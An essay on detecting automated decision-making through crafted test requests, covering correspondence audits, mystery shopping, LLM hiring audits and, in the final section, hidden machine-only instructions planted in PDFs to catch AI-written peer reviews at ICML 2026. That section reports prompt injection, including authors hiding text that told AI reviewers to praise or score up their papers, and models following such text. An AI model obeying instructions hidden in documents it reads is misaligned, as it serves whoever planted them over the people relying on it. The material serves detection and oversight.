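# Testing organizations with crafted requests to find automated decisions

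## What is an active test, and what could it show about automated decisions?

An active test is a request that an inspector makes and sends to an organization to study the response. The inspector might apply for a job, lodge a complaint or claim a benefit, and the organization handles the request as it would anyone else's. Researchers who study discrimination have worked this way for decades, chiefly through correspondence audits, which send fictitious written applications with randomly varied details and compare the replies. The same technique might help with the newer problem of finding out from outside whether a person or software made a decision.

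Once states agree to a delegation limit, a rule that reserves a class of decisions for people and forbids leaving them to AI, they need a way to check that organizations follow it. Checking is harder than writing the rule because the organization that makes a decision also holds nearly all the evidence of how it did so, including logs, drafts and records of staff hours. An outsider without access to this evidence sees only a letter with a name at the bottom.

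States might want to limit how far organizations delegate decisions to AI because of a risk described in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue there that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need human labor and judgment, and that this safeguard weakens as AI replaces both. Competition drives the replacement, since a company that keeps strict human oversight is likely to lose ground to rivals that hand authority to AI. This is a reason for a limit that binds everyone and for some way of checking that everyone keeps it. The scenario has critics, including *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), but there are reasons for a limit even if the scenario is wrong. For example, someone whose claim is denied may simply want a person to be accountable for the decision.

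### An invented agreement

Suppose a hypothetical agreement requires a named official to decide every refusal of a disability benefit but lets software grant claims on its own. The states that signed it have set up an inspectorate that may send test claims to any benefits agency. It invents claimants and their medical histories, and it files the claims through the same online form that everyone uses. It cannot enter the agency's offices or read its logs. In reply, it gets a letter that grants or refuses the benefit, gives reasons and carries an official's name.

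Each of these claims is a probe, which is a single crafted request within an active test. The inspectorate is the tester, the person or body that sends probes, often under an assumed identity.

Passive observation means drawing conclusions from what an organization does anyway, without sending it anything. If an agency issues 30,000 refusals a month under the names of twelve officials, each official has less than four minutes per refusal in a 160-hour working month, even with no other duties. That is grounds for suspecting automation, though it doesn't show what the officials did in that time.

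In an active test, an inspectorate writes the claim itself, so it knows exactly what a careful reader would find there and can send a second claim that differs in one detail. When it reads ordinary refusal letters, it does not know what the claimants sent in. The drawback of an active test is that an official may spend working time on a person who does not exist while real claimants wait.

### Reading, drafting and settling

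Software can do three different jobs between an organization receiving a claim and sending its reply. It can process the file by extracting a diagnosis from a scanned medical report, summarizing forty pages in one, or flagging a missing form. It can draft the reply by turning an official's decision into a letter that cites the relevant law. It can also determine the outcome, as when a claim fails because a program rated the claimant fit for work.

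The invented agreement is broken only if software makes the decision. An official has still decided if they read a machine-made summary, think about it and refuse, or if they refuse and have software write the refusal.

An automated judgment is a decision whose content software determined, whether or not a person signed it. For example, an official who approves whatever the software proposes might approve all 120 proposed refusals in her queue in one morning. All 120 are automated judgments, even though the letters carry her real name and the agency's log records her approval.

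Her case is easy because we know from the story what she was thinking. In practice, an official who agrees with the software 98 times in 100 may be approving its proposals blindly, or may be checking them carefully and finding that the software is good. To tell which, we would need to know what the official would have done with a bad proposal. If the agency's software seldom makes one, its ordinary letters contain almost no evidence of that.

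European data-protection law has had to deal with the same problem. Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025), a law firm's survey of court rulings, explains that Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, which it takes to mean decisions without meaningful human involvement. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024), on work through digital platforms, offers some guidance on what "meaningful" might require. It says that the people a platform puts in charge of overseeing automated decisions must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including authority to override the software. An official without that authority is plainly not deciding, but it is harder to say whether an official who has it and never uses it is deciding.

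Applied to a refused disability claim, the possibilities look like this:

| Arrangement at the agency | Who settles the refusal | Traces the letter might carry | Under the invented agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reads the file; the official decides and writes | The official | Slips typical of machine reading, such as a misread scan | Allowed |
| The official decides; software drafts the letter | The official | Machine-sounding prose, stock phrases repeated across letters | Allowed |
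| Software settles the claim; the letter goes out under the official's name | The software | Any of the above, perhaps a very fast reply | Breach |
| Software proposes; the official approves everything | The software, in substance | Any of the above, perhaps a slower reply | Breach, if "decide" means more than "sign" |

Traces in a letter can show that software read the file or drafted the reply, and both are allowed. For instance, text that software reads but a human reader does not see may reveal that a program processed the claim, but it gives no direct evidence of whether a person or a program made the decision. A lack of traces is not good evidence of compliance either, since an official can type out by hand a refusal that a program decided.

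Detecting that software reads claims does not show that it also decides them. Suppose that a hundred agencies use software to read claims, and that twenty of them break the rules by also letting it decide refusals. A perfect detector of machine reading would flag all hundred. An inspectorate that treated every positive as a breach would wrongly accuse eighty agencies, and the results would not help it identify the other twenty. A positive result is weaker evidence of a breach when machine reading is more common. If only twenty-five agencies used software, including the same twenty, then twenty of the twenty-five positives would be breaches, and a positive would be a strong lead.

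Evidence about whether an official or a program settled a claim has to come largely from the outcome, so the inspectorate needs claims that an attentive official and a program would probably decide differently. For example, a claimant ticks the box for "can walk 200 meters" by mistake, but the attached letter from a hospital consultant describes five years in a wheelchair. An official who reads both would grant the claim, or at least write back to ask, while a program that scores only the form would refuse it.

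One such refusal proves little, because officials get tired and miss things. A long run of them would be harder to explain away, especially if the agency granted matching claims without the slip. Even then, the inspectorate would have learned only that nobody weighed the consultant's letter, which could be the fault of a careless official as easily as a program. The method would also miss software good enough to notice the contradiction, and this limitation is growing. So a single probe will rarely establish who decided a particular claim, but a set of probes might establish that an agency's refusals, taken together, are unlikely to have come from officials who read the files.

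### Do delegation limits exist?

At least one treaty comes close to the invented agreement. The European Union and the United States have an agreement on passenger name records, the booking data that airlines hand to the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The text is published with the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 26 April 2012* (2012). The agreement took effect on 1 July 2012, and the EU's legal database lists it as in force. Under Article 7, the United States may not take decisions that significantly harm a person's legal interests if those decisions rest solely on automated processing of the booking data. Like the invented agreement, Article 7 limits only decisions that go against someone, but it does not require a named official. Because of the word "solely", it could also allow decisions made by a system whose every output a person approves.

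The two sides check compliance with the agreement through joint reviews under Article 23, for which DHS must give appropriate access to documents, systems and staff. Reviewers might not use that access to check every provision. At the first joint review, in July 2013, the EU team asked nothing about Article 7 and took US documents describing the system as evidence that DHS complied.

A wider evaluation followed in 2019. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2021) lists its methods as a questionnaire, two days of visits to DHS sites, conversations with analysts and other staff, and a review of documents, the earlier reviews and the relevant law. Test requests are not on the list. The US side supplied some of the information on condition that the EU team treat it as classified. The European Commission describes the DHS targeting system as decision support. The system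 compares travelers with databases and with patterns of known crime and flags possible matches. DHS staff look further into a match and may refer the traveler for a closer examination. In the terms used above, the software reads and proposes, and an officer who then questions the traveler face to face does much more than sign off on the software's proposal.

A second transatlantic agreement, on personal data in police cooperation, has a weaker version of the same limit. The two sides signed it in Amsterdam in June 2016. Article 15 of the text published by the US Department of Justice also rules out significant adverse decisions based solely on automated processing, "unless authorized under domestic law" and with safeguards that include a way to obtain human intervention. A party can therefore lift the limit by changing its own law. heise online's *US algorithms as border guards*, relying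 on a report by the news outlet Euractiv, describes the same exception in a draft EU–US framework on biometric and other border data.

The EU's platform-work directive has the plainest wording. Under Article 10, any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account or contract, or one that does equivalent harm, "shall be taken by a human being". Platforms must also disclose which categories of decision automated systems take and which they support. Article 10 is a delegation limit in the full sense, but it is EU legislation rather than a treaty between otherwise independent states. The directive took effect on 1 December 2024, and member states have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

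Newer treaties offer weaker protection or still need to be ratified. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labor standards, adopted a convention on platform work on 12 June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that it gives workers a right to request a written explanation and a review, with appropriate human involvement, of significant automated decisions that harm them. A person gets involved only after the automated decision, and only if the worker asks. Ius Laboris' *ILO adopts global standard on platform work* (2026) notes that governments must still choose whether to ratify the convention.

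The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization with 46 member states, has a general convention on AI, which the EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, including three by the organization's members (BABL AI, *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*). In mid-June 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed no date of entry into force for the EU.

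The wording of a rule determines what an inspector's test has to prove. If a human must make the decision, evidence that software made it is enough. If the rule forbids only decisions based solely on automated processing, the organization can point to the official who clicked "approve", and the inspector has to show that the approval was a formality. If the rule grants a review on request, an automated refusal is not in itself a breach, but a tester can request the review and see what happens.

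The invented agreement has the strict wording. Its inspectorate has test requests but no access to systems or staff, whereas the reviewers of the passenger-data agreement have that access under a treaty with no provision for test requests. Whether the inspectorate's position is workable depends on whether its test requests would reveal more than passive observation of the same agency, and on what ethics, national law and the states would have to permit before it sent the first one.

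## How do audit studies and mystery shopping work, and what have they measured?

The inspectorate in the invented agreement would send claims to an agency and compare the letters it gets back. Economists test employers in much the same way, and public bodies test landlords, insurers and government programs. Both groups know a good deal about how such tests work and how they can mislead. But they designed their tests to find out how organizations treat applicants, whereas an inspectorate would want to know who or what made the decision.

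### A correspondence audit, step by step

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a retail chain treats applicants with distinctively Black names worse than applicants with distinctively white ones. She builds each résumé by drawing at random from a stock of believable details, such as schools near the store and past jobs at local shops. In each pair of applications, she randomly chooses which one gets a distinctively Black name and which gets a distinctively white one. A better school is therefore equally likely to appear with either kind of name, and such differences even out over many pairs.

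She then sends both applications to the same vacancy about a day apart, each with its own phone number and email address. She waits thirty days and records whether the employer tried to get in touch, counting silence as a no.

Say she sends four pairs to each of five vacancies:

| Vacancy | Contacts, white names (of 4) | Contacts, Black names (of 4) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
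| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The employer contacted 7 of 20 white-named applicants (35%) and 5 of 20 Black-named applicants (25%). The estimated gap, D, is the average of the vacancy gaps, here 0.10 or ten percentage points. Its standard error, s, measures how far D would typically stray by luck, and it comes from how much the vacancies differ among themselves:

s² = Σ(d − D)² / (J(J − 1))

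Here d is the gap at one vacancy and J is the number of vacancies. In the example, s² = 0.075 / 20, so s is about 0.061, or 6.1 percentage points. The gap is only 1.6 times its standard error, which is weak evidence. With 125 vacancies that varied as much as these five, the standard error would fall to about 1.2 points. A ten-point gap would then be about eight times its standard error, which is strong evidence.

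Comparing applications within a vacancy matters because vacancies differ so much. The store contacted nobody about vacancy 4, perhaps because it had already filled the job. This affected both kinds of applicant equally, so it doesn't distort the comparison.

### From two cities to 108 companies

In the best-known study of this kind, published in 2004, University of Chicago economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés. According to *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), a research brief from the university's Becker Friedman Institute, résumés with names like Emily and Greg got 50% more callbacks than equivalent ones with names like Lakisha and Jamal. The callback rates were roughly 9.7% and 6.5%.

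That study could estimate average behavior among employers in two cities, but it provided very little information about any one of them. Kline, Rose and Walters (2021), in *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, set out to measure discrimination at individual companies. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large employers. For each company, they aimed for 125 entry-level vacancies, each in a different county, with eight applications per vacancy. The work ran from October 2019 to April 2021, with a break of several months for the pandemic. Assistants submitted most of the first wave by hand, and the team's own software submitted most of the later applications.

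Employers contacted about 24% of the applicants within thirty days. Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or 9%. The gap in percentage points is not far below the 2004 result, but the proportional gap is much smaller because these employers replied far more often. The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same employer, so a tester should report both.

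The averages also hid differences between companies. Companies contacted men and women equally often overall, but some clearly favored men and others favored women. An inspectorate that pooled results from all its agencies could similarly miss problems if one agency's errors offset another's.

### What can a test show about one company?

Chance affects each company's measured gap, so some of the 108 companies will look bad by luck alone. For each company, Kline and colleagues calculated a p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one measured if the company treated both groups alike. If none of the companies discriminated, about 5%, or five or six, should have had p-values below 0.05, but 31 did.

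They then estimated how many of the 108 had no gap at all. Companies without a gap produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so nearly all the large p-values come from them, and counting those gives a ceiling on their number. The ceiling came out at 39%. This makes it possible to estimate the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of wrong accusations among all the accusations made:

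false discovery rate = (p-value cutoff × share of companies with no gap) / (share of companies below the cutoff)

Accusing all 31 companies would give an expected share of false accusations of 0.05 × 0.39 / 0.287, or about 7%. Kline and colleagues wanted no more than 5%, so they used a stricter cutoff, which left 23 companies. They expected about one of those 23 to be innocent, though the method doesn't identify which one. When they replaced the 39% with a much more pessimistic figure, 20 companies still met the cutoff.

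They also asked whether a few prejudiced managers might account for each company's gap. At the 23 companies, there was discrimination in at least 20% of the vacancies, or in at least 25 counties at a typical company. That looks like a company-wide pattern, but they acknowledge that it does not reveal the policy behind it.

In a follow-up, *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2024) named the companies and graded 97 of them. They ranked one company below another only when they were at least 80% confident of the order, which produced three grades. They expected to have put 3.9% of pairs of companies in the wrong order. Companies with the worst grade contacted white applicants about 24% more often than Black applicants, against 3% for those with the best. The grades are not legal findings, but they suggest that regulators could use them to decide where to investigate. That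 seems about right for an inspectorate too, since a statistical pattern could be enough to justify visiting an agency without being enough to rule against it.

### Where judgment has more room

If discrimination enters through personal judgment, it should shrink when employers have to follow fixed criteria. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*. In 2016 and 2017, they sent four résumés with random names and qualifications to each of 9,220 job advertisements for new college graduates, for a total of 36,880 applications. About 15% led to a callback. The callback rate for Black men was 2.1 percentage points lower than for white men overall, but the gap was 5.1 points in management jobs and 1.7 points in office and administrative work.

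To explain the difference, Braun and colleagues built a discretion index, E, which is the share of an evaluation that rests on subjective judgment rather than verifiable criteria such as a test or certificate. In their model, employers read minority applicants less accurately when they rely on judgment. The extra noise in the assessment is E² × B × Δ, where B is how noisy judgment is in that job and Δ is how much noisier it gets for minority applicants. They calculate E from government data on the tasks each occupation involves. It ranges from 0.35 to 0.66 in their sample, so with B and Δ held constant, the extra noise is about three and a half times greater at the top than at the bottom. The model assumes that employers don't give less weight to noisier impressions. If they did, the prediction could weaken or even reverse.

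The best evidence comes from the credentials randomly assigned to the résumés. In low-discretion jobs, a sales internship narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by 4.1 points, and a combination of programming and data skills narrowed it by 3.7. Neither made any real difference in high-discretion jobs.

I would not rely too heavily on this. The study assigned internships at random, but not discretion, and jobs that involve discretion differ from others in many other ways. Five occupations supply about half of the relevant variation in tasks, and the main comparison across occupations has a p-value of 0.15 in a test that allows for this. Only the internship result remains statistically significant after a correction for testing six credentials. Kline and colleagues found that they could learn little about racial gaps from a job's tasks once they knew which company was hiring.

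An inspector can't infer from a small gap that software made the decisions, because software and a clerk with a checklist both apply fixed criteria. Braun and colleagues inferred discretion from the type of job and never saw who or what read the résumés.

### The variance objection

James Heckman and Peter Siegelman pointed out in 1993 that identical applications do not guarantee a fair comparison, because employers also guess at what an application leaves out. Those guesses may vary more for one group than for another, even if employers think equally well of both groups on average.

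Suppose an employer calls anyone who seems to clear a certain bar, and the résumés in a study fall one unit short of it. The employer's guesses about the missing information average zero for everyone, but their standard deviation is 1 for white applicants and 1.25 for Black applicants. Then 15.9% of white applicants and 21.2% of Black applicants clear the bar, so the study would find a five-percentage-point gap in favor of Black applicants even though the employer rates the two groups equally on average. If the résumés were one unit above the bar, the figures would be 84.1% and 78.8%, and the gap would favor white applicants. A difference in variance could also hide real discrimination.

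In 2012, the economist David Neumark published a correction for differences in how much employers' guesses vary between groups. It needs résumés of varying quality and assumes that a credential is worth the same to the employer whoever holds it. Suppose a certificate raises the callback rate from 15.9% to 30.9% for white applicants and from 21.2% to 34.5% for Black applicants. On the normal curve, white applicants move from 1.0 to 0.5 standard deviations below the bar, and Black applicants from 0.8 to 0.4. The certificate moved Black applicants only 0.8 times as far, so the guesses about them must vary 1.25 times as much. Multiplying their starting distance of 0.8 by 1.25 gives 1.0, the same as for white applicants, so their higher callback rate came entirely from the greater variance.

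The correction assumes that employers give the same certificate equal credit across groups. If they give Black applicants less credit for it, the correction will wrongly count that as a difference in variance. Results from Braun and colleagues give reason to doubt the assumption, since a credential seems to help some groups more than others in certain jobs. Braun and colleagues report their gaps as the combined effect of the two sources, without trying to separate them.

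US law makes the objection less pressing for a discrimination regulator. Kline and colleagues note that an employer whose decision to contact someone depends on perceived race has nominally violated the Civil Rights Act, whatever the motive. The objection still matters to an inspectorate looking for automated judgment, which needs to know how a difference arose.

### Does a 25% reply rate mean that people read the résumés?

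In TechTarget's *White-sounding names have edge in hiring, bias study says*, Patrick Kline said that the reply rate of about 25% in his data suggested that employers had reviewed a significant number of the résumés rather than screening them automatically.

I don't think the reply rate shows whether employers screened applications automatically. It would be good evidence against automatic screening if such screening rarely let a quarter of applicants through, but Kline and colleagues designed their applications to pass. When an employer required a personality test or another assessment, they filled in passing answers, so we should expect a healthy reply rate with or without a filter. If one company's recruiters read every application and called the best quarter, and another company's software rejected anyone who failed the questionnaire and invited the first quarter of those who passed, the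 reply rate would be the same. The reply rate also doesn't show why the other 76% of applicants heard nothing, and automatic screening would mostly show up in rejections.

The study's other evidence on whether software drives the racial gaps is mixed. Of the 108 companies, 83 used an outside provider's application system, and such providers often advertise automated screening. If the software were driving the gaps, companies with the same provider should have similar gaps. Kline and colleagues calculate that the provider explains 0.1% of the variation between companies, but their calculation seems to mix units. Their standard deviations, 0.6 points across providers and about 1.85 across companies, give roughly 10%, which is still small but harder to dismiss.

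They also found smaller racial gaps at companies that contacted applicants from a few central phone numbers. Central offices may supervise their recruiters better, or they may use more software. The sociologist Donald Tomaskovic-Devey told TechTarget that the bigger problem might well be unmonitored people in decentralized systems. But he also thought automation could matter more than the researchers realized, since machine-learning screens were already in use at the time.

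Kline's second argument is better than his first. He thought it "extremely unlikely" that any automated screen used names to reject people. If so, screening software could not have caused a gap between randomly assigned names, and any real gap must have come from people who saw the names and reacted to them. That was a reasonable inference about the screening software of 2020 and 2021, but it fails for software that reads the whole application, including the name, and responds to it.

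### The same test on language models

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, ran a correspondence audit directly on language models. They obtained real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing the name, pronouns and similar details. Then they asked eight models to rate each candidate from 1 to 5.

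Most of the models rated women somewhat above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates somewhat above white ones. Rewording the instructions or telling the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance made little difference. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), reports the same pattern. Its *Supplemental Material* covers eleven models, all now several generations old, and translates the ratings into differences in hiring rates of a few percentage points. It also mentions that ratings of the same application could vary by around half a point between runs.

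Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) found the opposite in *What's in a Name?*. They asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about named people in situations such as negotiating the price of a car. The advice was worse for names associated with racial minorities and women, and worst for names associated with Black women. Since some models favor the groups that human recruiters have tended to disfavor and others disfavor them, an inspector can't tell from the direction of a gap whether software is at work.

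Gaebler and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for other tasks or applicants, and that each use of a model needs its own audit. They also explain that a name swap can miss some discrimination. A program that deletes names and pronouns before rating applicants would pass the test perfectly, yet it could still penalize people through other details that reveal their race or gender. This is a realistic worry, because in the study's data a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately after the researchers had removed the obvious signs.

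An inspectorate would face a similar problem with any single probe, since a program that ignores the feature the probe varies will look innocent.

### Official mystery shopping

In mystery shopping, a tester checks a service by posing as an ordinary customer. Some public bodies have an explicit mandate to do this. New York City's Commission on Human Rights, for example, must test for discrimination in housing and jobs. However, the legal standing of organizations that gather evidence this way is unsettled in US law. Researchers have also used the method to test whether firms follow international rules. In the Global Shell Games project, they asked firms around the world to set up anonymous companies.

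The US Department of Housing and Urban Development has run paired tests since the 1970s. Two people of different races but similar age and finances ask about the same advertised home and separately record what happens. Its fourth national study, in 2012, included more than 8,000 tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Black testers were about as likely as their white partners to get an appointment, but agents told Black renters about 11.4% fewer available homes and Black homebuyers about 17% fewer. A study that recorded only who got an appointment would have missed most of this difference. Paired testers know what the study is about and may unintentionally behave differently, which is one reason economists turned to written applications.

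Other official tests have no comparison group, because the tester already knows the right answer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, applied for subsidized health insurance on the federal marketplace in the names of people who don't exist. The marketplace approved 11 of the 12 applications made by phone or online for 2014. In December 2025, GAO published preliminary results from a newer round. The marketplace had approved all four fictitious applicants for 2024, and 18 of the 20 for 2025 still had coverage in September 2025.

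GAO's samples were small, but it only wanted to know whether a false application could get through, and a single approval shows that one can. It would need many more applications to estimate how often real fraud succeeds.

These tests also show that a wrong decision is weak evidence of who made it. In the earlier round, a contractor's staff handled the supporting documents that GAO had forged. They had to look for obvious alterations but were not required to detect fraud. An outsider who saw only the approvals might have concluded that no person had looked at the files.

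Investigators have tested insurers in a similar way. In 2023, staff of the US Senate Finance Committee called 120 mental-health providers listed in the directories of 12 Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the federal insurance program for older people. They got an appointment 18% of the time. The calls showed that the directories were unreliable, but not whether a careless employee or an outdated database was to blame, though the effect on patients is the same either way.

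### What does not carry over

A discrimination regulator also doesn't need to know whether a recruiter or a program made the decision. An employer that treats Lakisha worse than Emily has broken the law either way, so the regulator only has to measure the difference in treatment. Under the invented agreement, an agency would be in breach if software refused the claims, even if it treated every claimant identically and correctly, and it could treat claimants badly and still comply if a named official made all the bad decisions.

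To infer from how a request was treated whether an official or a program decided it, an inspectorate would need to know how each responds to the same request. None of the studies above provide this, because none sent the same applications to both people and software and compared the results. Gaebler and colleagues knew that software had produced every rating because they ran it themselves. Kline and colleagues and Braun and colleagues wrote to employers whose procedures they couldn't see.

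The method would still be useful. An inspectorate could keep the pairs, the random assignment and the standard errors, but vary something like the wrongly ticked box on the disability claim instead of the name. Before relying on this probe, the inspectorate would have to try it on offices where officials are known to make the decisions, and on the kind of software it hopes to detect.

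## Can text that only a machine reads show that a machine handled the request?

Machine-only text is text that software extracts from a file but a person reading the page doesn't see. A tester can add it to a PDF by using white words on a white background or letters too small to notice.

Suppose the inspectorate in the invented agreement attaches a medical report to a disability claim and hides an instruction in it, telling any AI that reads the report to use an odd phrase in its reply. If the phrase turns up in the refusal letter, software almost certainly read the report and wrote at least part of the letter. The phrase is a clearer sign than the wrongly ticked box, because even a tired official won't write an odd phrase they have never seen.

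The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, traces the idea of hiding text for machines to a Twitter post in November 2024 and a research paper the following month, both meant to expose a weakness in AI-written reviews of scientific papers. Some scientists then cheated by hiding instructions in their own papers that told AI reviewers to praise them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Conference organizers later used the same technique to catch reviewers who let AI do their work, and their results are the best evidence on the method.

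### A random phrase and a hidden instruction

A scientist who reviews a paper for a conference gets a PDF and sends back a review of a page or more. Some organizers forbid reviewers to have a large language model (LLM) write the review. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes how an organizer could check.

The organizer compiles a long list of phrases and draws one at random for each paper. It hides an instruction in the paper's PDF telling any language model to include that phrase in its review. When the review comes back, the organizer checks whether it contains the paper's phrase.

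Rao and colleagues tried three kinds of phrase. The first was a bland opening, such as "This paper explores the key aspect", with a few options for each word and 1,200 possible combinations. The second was a technical term from the 1,000 rarest keywords in papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference, in 2024. The third was a made-up citation combining one of 9,999 common surnames with a year from 2014 to 2024, for 109,989 possibilities. They hid the instructions in white text at the end of the paper, in small French type, or in a font that displays different characters from those stored in the file.

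### Why chance rarely produces a hit

A reader commenting on Gelman's post suggested hiding an instruction to quote the film *The Princess Bride*. That would catch some AI-written reviews, but it would also flag human reviewers who like to quote the film. Counting how often past reviewers quoted it would give only an average rate, and a devoted fan would still be accused every time. Text classifiers, which judge from style whether AI wrote something, have the same weakness.

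A random draw solves this problem. Suppose a review written by a person happens to contain two of the 109,989 candidate citations. The organizer draws independently of the review, so the chance of picking one of those two is 2 in 109,989, or about 1 in 55,000. In general, a review that contains k candidates has a k in 109,989 chance of matching by accident. The organizer can cap this risk for every reviewer by setting a maximum k and ignoring any review that exceeds it.

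The organizer doesn't have to assume anything about how people write, but it does have to draw the phrase properly. The reviewer must not know which phrase was drawn, because a reviewer who finds the hidden instruction can repeat the phrase without using AI. An accused reviewer would also want proof that the organizer drew the phrase before the review came in.

A probe gives a false positive when it indicates a machine but a person made the decision. A conference that checks tens of thousands of reviews also has to limit the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive across all its tests. The usual method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. ICLR 2024 had 28,028 reviews, so at an acceptable risk of 5%, the organizer could flag a review only if its chance of an accidental match was below 1.8 in a million. That chance is 9.1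 in a million even for a review with a single candidate, so the organizer could not flag any review.

Rao and colleagues found a less wasteful limit:

family-wise error rate ≤ (candidate phrases found in all the reviews together) / (number of candidate phrases on the list)

The organizer counts every appearance of any candidate before checking which phrase belongs to which paper. The ICLR 2024 reviews, written for papers with no hidden instructions, contained about 0.025 candidate citations each, or roughly 700 in total. Dividing 700 by 109,989 gives about 0.6%, so the organizer could flag every match in the whole conference with less than a 1% chance of making any false accusation. If the total is too high, the organizer leaves out the reviews or phrases that contribute most to it.

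To test this, Rao and colleagues mixed 100 AI-written reviews containing phrases requested by hidden instructions into the real ones. When the phrases were citations, and the family-wise error rate was limited to 1%, the method found all 100 and flagged no human reviewer. When they were technical terms, it found none of the 100, even after setting aside 3,477 reviews, because the average review already contained 4.7 of the 1,000 candidate terms. The list of candidate phrases therefore has to be long, and the phrases have to be ones that people rarely write by chance.

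### How often does the phrase come through?

The 100 reviews already contained their phrases, so finding them all doesn't show how often a language model obeys the instruction. That rate is the test's sensitivity, the chance that a probe leaves its mark when a machine handled the request. Rao and colleagues measured it on up to 100 ICLR papers per model, using GPT-4o, o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also had Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase reviews that contained the phrase, as a reviewer might to hide their use of a language model.

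| Phrase | Candidates | Share of AI-written reviews with the phrase (white text) | Share that kept it after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening words | 1,200 | 80–96% | 0% |
| Technical term | 1,000 | 45–95% | 81–95% |
| Made-up citation | 109,989 | 95–100% | 94–100% |

The ranges show the variation across models. Citations did best on both measures, presumably because a model that rewrites a sentence tends to keep the names in it. Results varied much more with other ways of hiding the instruction. The special font worked at least 87% of the time with the two OpenAI models but almost never with Gemini. French instructions produced the citation more than 90% of the time but seldom the opening words or the technical term.

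Asking the model whether a paper contains hidden text is a weak defense. GPT-4o detected the citation instruction only 19% of the time, and sometimes followed it even after detecting it. Cutting off the last page is a better defense because the instruction works less often in the middle of the paper. When Rao and colleagues moved it there, it worked in 46% of cases in one setup and 21% in another.

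The method also worked on 52 grant proposals to the US National Science Foundation, where GPT-4o included the phrase in 77% to 89% of its reviews. These proposals are a little closer to a government agency's files, but the reviews were still long, free-form text.

Newer models have replaced all of these, and the choice of model can matter a lot. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested 12 models on papers that carried hidden text meant to raise their scores. With the Gemini models and GPT-4o-mini, the text lifted 65% to 76% of low-scoring papers above the acceptance threshold, but the GPT-5 models were much more resistant. A model that does not inflate a score might still add a harmless phrase when hidden text tells it to. But people also use hidden instructions for fraud, so developers have good reason to make models ignore all of them. A tester would have to measure sensitivity again for each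 new model, usually without knowing which one the organization uses.

### ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used this method on its own reviewers in 2026. Its published rules set out two policies. Policy A banned language models at every stage of reviewing, apart from incidental use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use a model to help them understand a paper and polish their prose, but not to judge the paper. For example, they couldn't ask it about strengths and weaknesses or have it suggest key points for the review. The organizers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said that either policy would do. Under the rules, reviewers who broke their policy could have their own papers rejected.

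The organizers describe their test in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, drew two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in its PDF to include both in the review. The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion.

Using two phrases per paper instead of one makes accidental matches far rarer. Suppose a typical review happens to contain ten of the 170,000 phrases and the conference receives 80,000 reviews. The organizers should expect about five accidental matches with one phrase per paper, but only about 0.00025 with two, because both phrases would have to be among the ten. For the real Policy A reviews, the organizers calculated a family-wise error rate of 0.0001, which is a one in ten thousand chance of wrongly flagging even one of them.

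The organizers flagged and removed 795 Policy A reviews by 506 reviewers. Of these reviewers, 51 had more than half of their reviews flagged, so the organizers also deleted their remaining reviews and dropped them from the reviewer pool. Of the 506, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, who review other people's papers as part of submitting their own. The organizers rejected the 497 papers tied to these 398 reviewers, about 2% of all submissions.

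A person checked every flagged review before the organizers acted on it, because the figure of 0.0001 covers only coincidence. A reviewer who noticed the hidden instruction and complained about it might quote both phrases. *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that a reviewer for NeurIPS 2026, another conference that hid instructions in papers, found hidden text after converting a PDF to Word. A blind reviewer whose screen reader reads out the whole file might also hear such text.

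After the announcement, some flagged reviewers wrote to the organizers to admit they had broken the policy. Agarwal and colleagues don't say how many, so the admissions support the method but don't measure its accuracy.

The method probably missed many others. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time. But the method was public for almost the whole review period, so reviewers had time to learn about it and remove the instruction or rewrite the output. Agarwal and colleagues think it may have caught only the most careless reviewers, who gave the PDF to a model and pasted its answer into the review form.

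The 795 reviews were about 1% of all ICML reviews, but that total includes reviews under Policy B, which the organizers did not penalize, so 1% isn't the rate at which reviewers broke the ban. The organizers' account doesn't give the number of reviews under Policy A. If half of all reviews fell under Policy A, about 2% of those were flagged, and if a quarter did, about 4% were.

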